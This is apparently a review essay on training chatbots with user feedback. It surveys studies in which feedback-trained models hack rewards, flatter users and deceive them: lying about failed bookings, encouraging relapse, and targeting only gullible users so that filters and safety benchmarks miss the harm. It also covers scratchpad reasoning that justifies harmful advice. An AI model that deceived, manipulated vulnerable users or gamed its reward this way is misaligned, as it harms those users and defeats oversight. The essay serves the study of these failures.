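*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of how such signals affect a chatbot's responses. The researchers used conversations with BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, to train classifiers to predict different signals, then had each classifier choose the best of 20 draft responses. Choosing drafts likely to get any reply raised the share of controversial responses from 17% to 24.5% and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. The researchers suggest that provoking people may get them to send one more message. Crowdworkers liked these responses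 no better than the original chatbot's. When the classifier instead predicted a joyful reply of at least five words, only 8.5% of responses were controversial and 6% unfriendly, and crowdworkers clearly preferred them to the originals. However, a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as social injustice.

### Users or annotators

Han and colleagues argue that annotators apply researchers' guidelines, and that the annotators' judgements may not match the priorities of a chatbot's many and varied users. Irvine and colleagues add that annotation is slow and expensive, and that annotators find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is. Pang and colleagues point out that existing users are the best available sample of future users.

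Han and colleagues are right that annotators are poor substitutes for users. But the people who give hearts are not a representative sample of users either. Someone who gives hearts freely can reward dozens of replies, while a user who never reacts can't reward even the most useful one. Hearts also don't measure most of what Han and colleagues say they want to deliver, which includes usefulness and trust. They concluded that their classifier was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

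Another group at Meta kept annotators as its main source of reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Their reasons fit Han's results closely. Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and they often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question. The team used only the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help select example replies for training.

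Engagement remained the goal when Meta relied on annotators. They ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta judged each version by how much people used it. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. Therefore, although annotators can keep a chatbot from saying goodbye at random, they cannot protect users from an objective that the company has told them to apply. They did not prevent reward hacking either. The reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, yet active users spent less effort on the new version, which used far too many emojis.

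User feedback is a better training signal when users' behaviour depends on whether the answer worked. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses as often as every five hours. In one test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Here too, the model learned to hack its reward. It asked needless clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Training on heart reactions had halved the number of follow-up questions Meta's model asked, so in both cases a quirk of the reward, rather than the user's need, determined how often the model asked questions.

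Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks succeed less easily with real users, who are trying to get something done, than in simulated training, where cheating simply produces a higher score. This is convincing for programmers, who will usually notice code that fails, but it applies much less to someone looking for comfort, who may like a flattering reply and never find out that it was bad advice.

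OpenAI returned to user signals despite its experience with GPT-4o. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman told staff in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the article, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach, which had significantly raised the number of daily users. According to a passage from the same article quoted by ziyunli, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions with a lot of this training showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

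## Training on simulated users, some of them easily led

Meta and OpenAI published averages across all their users, which cannot show whether a chatbot trained on user feedback treats some people much worse than others. Researchers can test this with simulated users, because they decide which users are vulnerable and no real person gets bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots learned to lie about bookings and to encourage drug use. When only 2% of users were easily led, the chatbots harmed those users and behaved well with the rest.

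### The incentive to influence whoever approves

The experiment grew out of a theoretical argument that training a system to win people's approval gives it an incentive to influence them. Each premise can be disputed.

Training makes replies more common if they earn reward for any reason, but it can only reinforce replies that the chatbot already writes occasionally. A model that never encourages drug use, for example, cannot be rewarded for doing so. Safety training might therefore prevent a chatbot from learning to manipulate users, but only experiments can show how often it does.

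The reward also has to come from someone's approval. That is much less true of mathematics and code than of a conversation about a drinking problem, where approval may be most of what a developer can measure.

Approval depends on a person's beliefs, mood and preferences, and a reply can change all of these. This is equally true of good teaching. Someone who has just learned what a confidence interval is will judge the next answer about a medical trial differently, and probably better.

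It is more contestable that changing a person can pay better than serving them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how it could. Let $\theta_t$ be everything about a person at step $t$ that affects their judgement. A system that learns from live reactions maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(a_1;\theta_1) + r(a_2;\theta_2) + \dots + r(a_H;\theta_H)\right]$$

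where $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$, $r(a_t;\theta_t)$ is the rating that the person gives it in their state of mind at that moment, and $H$ is the number of steps that count. The system's actions also affect $\theta$ at later steps, so making the person easier to please is one way to raise the total. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one 100. If doing nothing earns 0, the system breaks even after two steps and profits from the third onwards.

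Most chatbots learn from one reply at a time, so a chatbot in this position would receive only the −100. Carroll and colleagues agree that a short horizon removes some incentives to influence people, but find it can create others. For example, training only on immediate reactions does not discourage a comforting reply that the user will regret next week.

Even if all of this is right, the influence isn't necessarily bad. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, and the assistant learns that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her earlier self. We can't determine from the mathematics whether to judge this outcome by her earlier or later preferences. Always using the earlier ones doesn't solve the problem, because a therapy chatbot would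 then keep endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought that a user was about to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of the system's goal. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action.

Williams and colleagues largely avoid this difficulty by choosing cases in which few people would defend the chatbot.

### The four settings

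The researchers created four kinds of conversation, divided into 28 topics such as gambling and restaurant reservations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so that none appeared twice in a training run.

| Setting | Situation | What wins a good rating | Average rating before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by a harmful habit they already have | Encouraging the habit | 4.30 → 8.61 |
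| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | Hiding the failure | 2.91 → 8.28 |
| Risky acts | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Getting the user to go ahead, which they then enjoy | 8.35 → 9.50 |
| Politics | The user asks a question that hints at their own view | Agreeing strongly | 6.76 → 9.62 |

Ratings run from 1 to 10. In these runs all the users were easily led, meaning that a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. (The researchers call such users "gameable".)

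The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B, a small open model that already had safety training. The same model also played the user and rated the replies. For conversations about risky acts, the researchers found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini instead. They repeated the experiment with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Learning from a single thumbs-up

The method used for InstructGPT needs comparisons between replies to the same message, but a user who presses thumbs-up has usually seen only one reply. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad and needs no separate reward model. In the paper's tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed a leading method that needs paired replies.

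The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory says that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. KTO treats replies in a similar way. Let

$$\ell = \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

measure how much more likely the chatbot $\pi$ is to write reply $y$ than a reference model $\pi_0$ is. The reference point $z$ is the average of $\ell$ over the chatbot's own replies, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. The value of a labelled reply is then

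$$v = \begin{cases} \sigma(k(\ell - z)) & \text{if the reply got a thumbs-up} \\ \sigma(k(z - \ell)) & \text{if it got a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula and $k$ sets how quickly the value levels off. Training maximises the average value, and a developer can give good and bad replies different weights.

Before training, $\ell$ and $z$ are both 0 and every reply has a value of 0.5. Suppose $k$ is 0.1, as Williams and colleagues set it. If $\ell$ for a thumbs-up reply rises to 10 while $z$ rises only to 2, the reply's value rises to 0.69. If $z$ also rises to 10, the value stays at 0.5. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by changing all its replies equally and has to learn what distinguishes the ones that get a thumbs-up.

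The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a label that strongly contradicts what the chatbot has already learned has little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because real feedback is noisy. But it can make the chatbot ignore examples that are hard but important. They prove that if users disagree about which of two replies to a message is better, KTO with its default weights shifts the chatbot towards the majority's choice.

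Williams and colleagues applied KTO repeatedly. In each round, the chatbot had 160 conversations per environment. They trained it on the ten with the highest ratings, labeled thumbs-up, and the ten with the lowest, labeled thumbs-down. They then repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. They had first tried asking the simulated users for an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but language models were very bad at this.

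Training only on the best conversations, a simpler method than KTO, led to similar behaviour in early tests, though more slowly and less reliably. The researchers therefore attribute the behaviour to the feedback rather than to KTO.

### What the chatbot learned

Llama behaved well before training, apart from some bad advice about risky acts. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the conversations separately from the simulated users, also found more problematic behaviour in the Gemma models after training.

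In a therapy-style conversation, a chef who had stayed off heroin since an overdose asked about taking a little before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called this a great idea. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem how to take medicine from work and sell it without anyone noticing. In political conversations, it agreed with users no matter how extreme their views were, and in one case praised Stalin's use of force.

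The booking chatbot often claimed that a failed booking had succeeded, even when the error message included an instruction not to give false information. Other times it cast doubt on the user's plans, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. In the conversations about risky acts, the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. When a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, the chatbot suggested taking a little break.

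These behaviours support different parts of the incentive argument. The booking chatbot is rewarded for giving the user a false belief, and the chatbot advising on risky acts is rewarded for changing what the user does. In therapy talk and politics, the users already want agreement and the chatbot only has to supply it. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over the older "feedback tampering" because tampering suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. Their results are strong evidence that training produces whatever behaviour a user will approve of, but weaker evidence about whether it would change people's preferences to make them easier to please.

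Some of the behaviour also spread to settings the chatbots had not been trained in. The chatbot trained on risky acts consistently lied about bookings, and its average rating there rose from 2.91 before training to 7.68. The therapy chatbot scored 9.56 in politics, almost as high as the chatbot trained on politics.

### Why 2% is enough

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to drink, so the researchers ran therapy talk again with two kinds of simulated user. Most now rated sound advice more highly, and as few as 2% were easily led. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user, like those a memory feature might keep, which included character traits. An easily led user might believe the chatbot's advice was infallible, while other users were independent or open to feedback.

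After training, the chatbot encouraged the easily led users' harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the researchers wrote two profiles of a restaurant owner who kept losing his temper with his staff and wife, identical except for his character traits. The chatbot offered to help the independent version find the causes of his anger, but told the easily led version to yell more often.

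An example shows why training leads to this. Suppose honest replies score 0.9 with most users and 0.2 with the 2% who are easily led, while flattering replies score 0.1 with most users and 0.95 with the easily led.

| Policy | Score with 98% of users | Score with the other 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.886 |
| Flattering with everyone | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.117 |
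| Honest with most, flattering with the 2% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.901 |

Flattering everyone would score very badly, but flattering only the easily led users scores 0.015 higher on average than honesty. This is 2% of the 0.75 that flattery gains with an easily led user, so targeting would still score best if the group were much smaller. The small average difference also understates the pressure on the chatbot, because it learns from individual conversations, and flattery gains the full 0.75 in each one with an easily led user.

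KTO favors the majority when users disagree about replies to the same message. This does not help here because the notes make the two groups' conversations different, so the chatbot can satisfy both.

The real ratings followed the same pattern. A chatbot trained only on easily led users scored 1.42 with other users, down from 6.79 before training, so they would soon have complained. When 2% of the training users were easily led, the chatbot scored 7.14 with the others, slightly better than before training. Its score with the easily led users rose from 4.3 to 6.5, about half the increase seen when all the training users were easily led.

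The researchers' post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which has the same title as their paper, argues that the number of exploitable examples matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training data concerns Paris. On this view, popular chatbots are especially at risk, because 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 10 million. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides some support, showing that a single user could plant false facts in a feedback-trained model for all its users, using only prompts and votes. However, that attack was deliberate and did not target vulnerable people.

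Targeting is harder when the chatbot has to guess who is easily led. If $p$ is the probability that the current user is, then with the invented ratings flattery pays when

$$0.95p + 0.1(1-p) > 0.2p + 0.9(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 0.52. If half of all users are easily led, almost any clue is enough. If only 2% are, the clue has to be about 52 times as common among them as among other users.

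Williams and colleagues did test weaker clues, but in those tests half of the users were easily led. In one version, the notes mentioned only whether a user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to harm the users who liked red. Another version had no notes, and the users' opening messages differed only subtly. The chatbot struggled to distinguish the users after one message but did better after two. In a third version, even the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to rely on how the conversation developed. In the last two versions, 75% of conversations with easily led users were harmful, but so were 20% of those with other users.

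These tests show that a chatbot doesn't need a label saying "gullible" to identify easily led users, but not that subtle clues would be enough when only 2% of users are easily led. The researchers expect the error rates to depend on how common such users are. A long conversation or a detailed memory might contain a strong enough clue, but nobody has tested this with real records.

### Safety data and AI filters

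The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour, including the harmlessness comparisons Anthropic had collected in 2022, into each round of training. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

The second approach was to have another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. For this filter, the researchers tried a simple question about harm, a written list of principles and a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. No version was clearly best. Filtering often reduced the harm but never solved the problem, and it failed in two different ways.

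In therapy talk and politics, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to write them. Training pushes a chatbot towards higher ratings, and it can learn what gets them from harmless examples. If users prefer a reply that sympathises with the wish to smoke over one that gently discourages it, both may pass the filter, and the chatbot can learn that more encouragement is better. It then goes further than any example it was trained on. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost all of the therapy conversations.

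A developer would therefore have to remove the harmful examples and also ensure that, among the acceptable ones, slightly worse replies don't consistently get higher ratings, which is much harder. Filtering live replies would work better against this failure, since the filter could detect most of the harmful ones. The chatbot would still generate them, though, and any that the filter missed could reach users.

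In the other two settings, the filter often did not detect the harm. It stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted ballet tickets but worried that *Swan Lake* might be slow. When an error prevented the purchase, the chatbot agreed with the worry and suggested looking at other performances. This was arguably worse than lying, because a user would eventually discover a false booking but might never suspect the advice. The filter missed it even though it could see the error and its instructions explained that users could not, and that hiding the error was a form of deception.

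### Safety tests that miss the harm

Someone testing the finished chatbot with standard benchmarks could easily have missed what it had learned. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests from Sharma's team and one test of toxic language, in all of which a higher score is worse.

| Chatbot | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
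| Therapy talk, all users easily led | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% easily led | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The tests detected some of the change when all users in therapy talk were easily led. They detected none when only 2% were, because the test questions did not come with notes about a vulnerable user. The safety data made the therapy chatbot look safer than the original model but barely changed its harmful behaviour.

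A commenter on the researchers' post asked whether the tests would detect the problem if they included those notes. One of the researchers guessed that the scores would be much worse. Including them seems a sensible way to test a chatbot that has a memory. But only the developer has the conversations that the chatbot trained on, so outsiders would have to guess which traits to include, and few would think of a liking for red.

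### Reasoning that justifies the harm

Another possible safeguard is to read the chatbot's reasoning. In the preprint of the same paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe giving a trained therapy chatbot a private scratchpad for planning its reply. The chatbot had no scratchpad during training, so training had never directly rewarded any particular reasoning.

The chatbot's reasoning still changed, and in most cases it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. When a restaurant owner who was trying to stop taking methamphetamine worried about staying awake at work, the chatbot wrote in its scratchpad that he needed to keep his job and that the drug was the only way to do so. When the notes instead described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the same chatbot planned to warn him about relapsing.

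To rule out such an argument, the researchers then wrote a case in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user. In its scratchpad, the chatbot concluded that the doctors were wrong. It advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts, the only time in the whole analysis that reasoning changed its advice. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who come up with reasons for what they already want to do. Occasionally the chatbot did write openly about exploiting a user's weaknesses.

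This evidence is fairly weak. It consists of selected examples, and to get detailed reasoning the researchers had to use what they call a very extreme prompt, which repeatedly asked the chatbot to explain its motives. A model's written reasoning also may not determine its reply, so the scratchpad is not conclusive evidence of whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. The examples still suggest that a monitor looking for openly malicious plans would miss many harmful replies.

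### How much the experiment shows about real users

The main weakness is that the researchers built the users' bad judgement into the experiment. For the conversations about overspending, they told the model playing an easily led user that this person "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The notes describe such users as gullible, but as raters they reward only validation, which is different from being gullible. Training on such ratings unsurprisingly produced validation. The more informative results are that it overcame the model's safety training so quickly and that it produced different behaviour for different users.

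Williams and colleagues reply that the effect needs only a small minority of real users to rate like this. They expect such a minority because some people like to hear that they are right, some rate a reply before its consequences appear, and some cannot see what the chatbot did. A few may want to teach it bad behaviour. This is a good answer to the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users. It is less convincing about how strong the effect would be, because real ratings, like the hearts at Meta, are much rarer and less consistent than simulated ones.

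Other features of the experiment favour the harmful behaviour. The booking tool always fails, and users who take a risk always enjoy it. The researchers accept that this is unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does.

They simulated users because repeatedly deploying a chatbot to real ones and retraining it would be expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. For evidence from real people, they point to the study by Wen's team, in which human evaluators judged the outputs. They argue that users should be easier to manipulate than those evaluators, since a chatbot usually knows nothing about an annotator. Later criticism of that study's question-answering runs weakens this support.

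They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. This suggests that such training may contribute to the harm, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people, and there are only a handful of cases.

A chatbot might also learn the quirks of one simulated user instead of what people like. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes this problem in training AI agents and calls it user-simulator hacking. High scores with a very predictable simulator hid a loss of robustness, which the researchers found when they tested the agents with other simulators. Making the simulator's behaviour more varied reduced the problem. Williams and colleagues used a single model to supply the ratings in most settings, so some of the increase in their scores may come from user-simulator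 hacking. The harm itself is probably real, since a different model judged it and the published replies are plainly dangerous. The problem matters beyond this experiment because, according to *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a growing body of research suggests that training on simulated users holds substantial promise.

Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. They tried rewarding conversations of up to ten steps, which should have given the chatbot more opportunity to influence users, but training was unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

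### A wider test in 2026

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, reran versions of therapy talk, risky acts and politics with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were easily led. The researchers measured targeted harm, meaning how much more harmful each chatbot was to those users than to the others. Larger models did less targeted harm in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in risky acts and politics (0.81 and 0.72).

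To find out why, the researchers changed the risky-acts setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and harm. Larger models became clearly safer only after the researchers also described the user's vulnerability in the notes and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. The larger models seem to have responded better to explicit warnings, but they were also better at recognising, from writing alone, which users wanted validation, and at exploiting them. This is worrying for general-purpose chatbots, which receive plenty of writing from their users and usually have no therapist's role to make them cautious.

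Safety training, rather than model size itself, provided the protection in therapy conversations. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in those conversations as the smallest chatbots. Eshuijs and colleagues used a training method called GRPO, in which the chatbot wrote five replies to each message and learned from the differences in their ratings. If a safety-trained model almost never writes harmful replies, GRPO has none to reinforce. Williams and colleagues used another method, KTO, and selected the best 10 of 160 conversations, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the training data. The choice of method may therefore matter more than Williams and colleagues suggested when they blamed only the feedback.

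The new study also shows that approval need not lead to harm, even with easily led users. Several larger models earned high ratings in therapy talk with much less harmful replies, and asking the user questions helped raise the rating. But a developer could not have identified the safe models in advance. Three of the Qwen models at first treated the two groups the same in therapy talk, yet the 4-billion-parameter model ended up more harmful than the two smaller models in its family. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers tried did not predict the harm either. A sycophancy test predicted it well for risky acts but not for therapy talk.

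Eshuijs and colleagues checked their AI judge of harm against human ratings of 150 replies, and it agreed with the human raters almost as well as they agreed with one another. The simulated users' ratings are less reliable, because a second language model often disagreed with them. The study did not test a 2% minority of easily led users, and its largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots.

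## How flattering and guilt-inducing chatbots affect people

Training a chatbot on users' approval endangers them mainly if real people approve of conversations that harm them. Williams and colleagues had to build such approval into their simulated users. Studies of real people partly support this assumption. People mostly gave higher ratings to chatbots that flattered them or agreed with their false beliefs, but they reacted badly when a chatbot was openly controlling or when they regretted following its advice.

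### How often chatbots side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for social sycophancy, their term for affirming a user's actions, outlook or self-image rather than a factual claim. A chatbot can flatter users in this way even while contradicting them, for example by telling a user who says "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

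The researchers collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply from Reddit or a professional columnist. They added 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all by people the forum had blamed. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The approval rate is the share of approving replies among those that took a clear side.

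| Messages | People's approval rate | Models' average approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Disputes in which Reddit blamed the author | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts | No human replies | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. Reports differ on whether this means 49% or 49 percentage points, but the paper's other numbers show that it means percentage points. One of its charts labels the advice results as differences from a 39% human baseline. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give counts for every model, which work out to an average approval rate of 87%. That is 48 points above the human rate, and more than twice as high. A 49% increase on the human rate would have brought the models only to 58%. The 49-point figure is probably the average gap across the three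 sets of messages, assuming people approve of none of the harmful acts.

These rates exclude roughly 70% of the replies to requests for advice, from people and models alike. Those replies were neutral or only implied approval, and the researchers left them out because human checkers could not label them consistently. Across all replies in the preprint, the models explicitly approved 25% of the time and people 12%. The models still approved twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points. People openly disapproved in 19% of their replies and the models in only 3%, so the rarity of open disapproval from the models matters at least as much as their extra approval.

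Although top-voted Reddit comments may be blunter than most people's advice, the researchers got similar results for the disputes using crowdworkers' judgements. Companies have since replaced most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, but the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is still useful. OpenAI's own tests had shown GPT-5 to be much less sycophantic, yet both models had an approval rate of 91% on the requests for advice. (The study used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew.) A model can evidently improve on one company's measure of sycophancy without becoming more willing to criticise what a user has done.

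### What approval does to someone in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had blamed but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read one reply, which either took that person's side or said they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

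The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
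| Likelihood of coming back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the flattering version more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

A warm, friendly tone made little difference to how people judged the dispute. Readers rated a reply lower if they thought an AI had written it, but flattery changed their view of the dispute about as much either way. Labeling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery. Few participants seem to have noticed the bias. About as many described the flattering chatbot as objective or unbiased (7%) as described the critical one that way (8%). Raters who think flattery is an honest assessment have no reason to give it a lower rating.

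The experiments did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers told the critical version to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the results show that people prefer approval to condemnation. Real chatbots rarely condemn anyone, and a reward model mostly scores flattering replies against milder ones. The experiments cannot rule out that people would rate a tactful reply that explains the other person's side as highly as a flattering one.

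The lack of a neutral chatbot also makes the harm harder to judge. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had agreed that the person was in the wrong, so participants who became more certain they were right were probably mistaken. For the live chats, the researchers sought ambiguous conflicts, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. Some of those participants may have owed nobody an apology, in which case the critical chatbot did the harm by persuading them to think they owed one. The flattering chatbot was at least realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved of users at similar rates when the researchers gave them the same conversations without special instructions.

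Together, these findings are strong evidence that a chatbot's approval makes people surer of themselves and raises the ratings they give it. They are weaker evidence that people end up worse off, because the researchers measured intentions within minutes of the conversation and did not find out whether anyone's relationship suffered.

### Thumbs-up for risky conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people rate real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in *Who's in Charge?*. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

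It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will disempower the person.

| Potential for | How it arises | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot could give the user a false picture of reality | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgements | The user hands moral judgements to the chatbot | The user trusts only its ethical guidance |
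| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions that depend on values | The user outsources decisions in many areas of life |

This potential does not always lead to harm. A doctor, for example, has this kind of power over a patient and usually uses it well. The researchers also exclude changes that leave a person's judgement intact, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

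Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had filtered out those with no apparent relevance. It rated 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

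Some transcripts contained evidence that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that did not fit their values. Many of these users had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then regretted it. The researchers think the true rates are higher, because a person who regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

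Claude distorted beliefs mostly by validating what users already suspected, a form of flattery, and much less often by inventing facts. In a typical case, a user suggested that someone was watching them, Claude emphatically agreed, and the user built a larger theory on its answer.

To see how people rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, or adopted moral judgements that were not their own, received a much smaller share.

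The difference probably depends on whether users realize that something went wrong. Someone who sends a breakup message and then feels that "it wasn't me" realizes it, while someone who now believes that their colleagues are conspiring against them thinks the chatbot helped uncover the truth. But the low ratings for distorted actions are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up.

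The high ratings do not prove that people prefer the risky replies. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask a chatbot whether they are a good person may be generous raters, just as cheerful users may have given many of Meta's heart reactions. The subject of the conversation is less likely to explain the ratings, since the pattern was consistent across subjects. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

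Flagged conversations became more common among those users rated over the year, especially from the middle of 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. New versions of Claude may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. As the models improved, fewer people may have had ordinary errors to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

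### What the reward model preferred

Training depends on how different replies to the same message score. The thumbs data cannot show this, so Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model directly. They wrote 360 artificial conversations in which a user, for example, asks Claude to confirm a claim or make a decision for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which supported disempowerment. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which picks the reply that scores highest, with a reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

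Selecting from more drafts barely changed the share of disempowering replies. By the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for best-of-N selection, such replies ranked about as high as the others on average. This is better than the thumbs data would predict, since they suggest that a reward based only on users' approval might favour disempowering replies. It also means that stronger optimisation against this reward model would not remove them. In the same test, a hypothetical judge that always chose a safer reply when one was available would have removed many of them.

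An average near zero can result from a preference for disempowering replies to some messages and against them for others, as Shapira's team found with sycophancy. The conversations were also far from typical. The researchers chose them because a smaller version of Claude, instructed to encourage dependence, had readily produced disempowering replies to them.

It is also debatable how many of these replies were bad. When a user asked for a moral judgement, the grader counted a direct answer as disempowering and approved of refusing, asking for consent or referring the user back to their own values. Many people would find those responses evasive. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and people can have good reasons for deferring.

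### Goodbyes that keep people talking

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. Across three collections of real conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it was higher among longer conversations.

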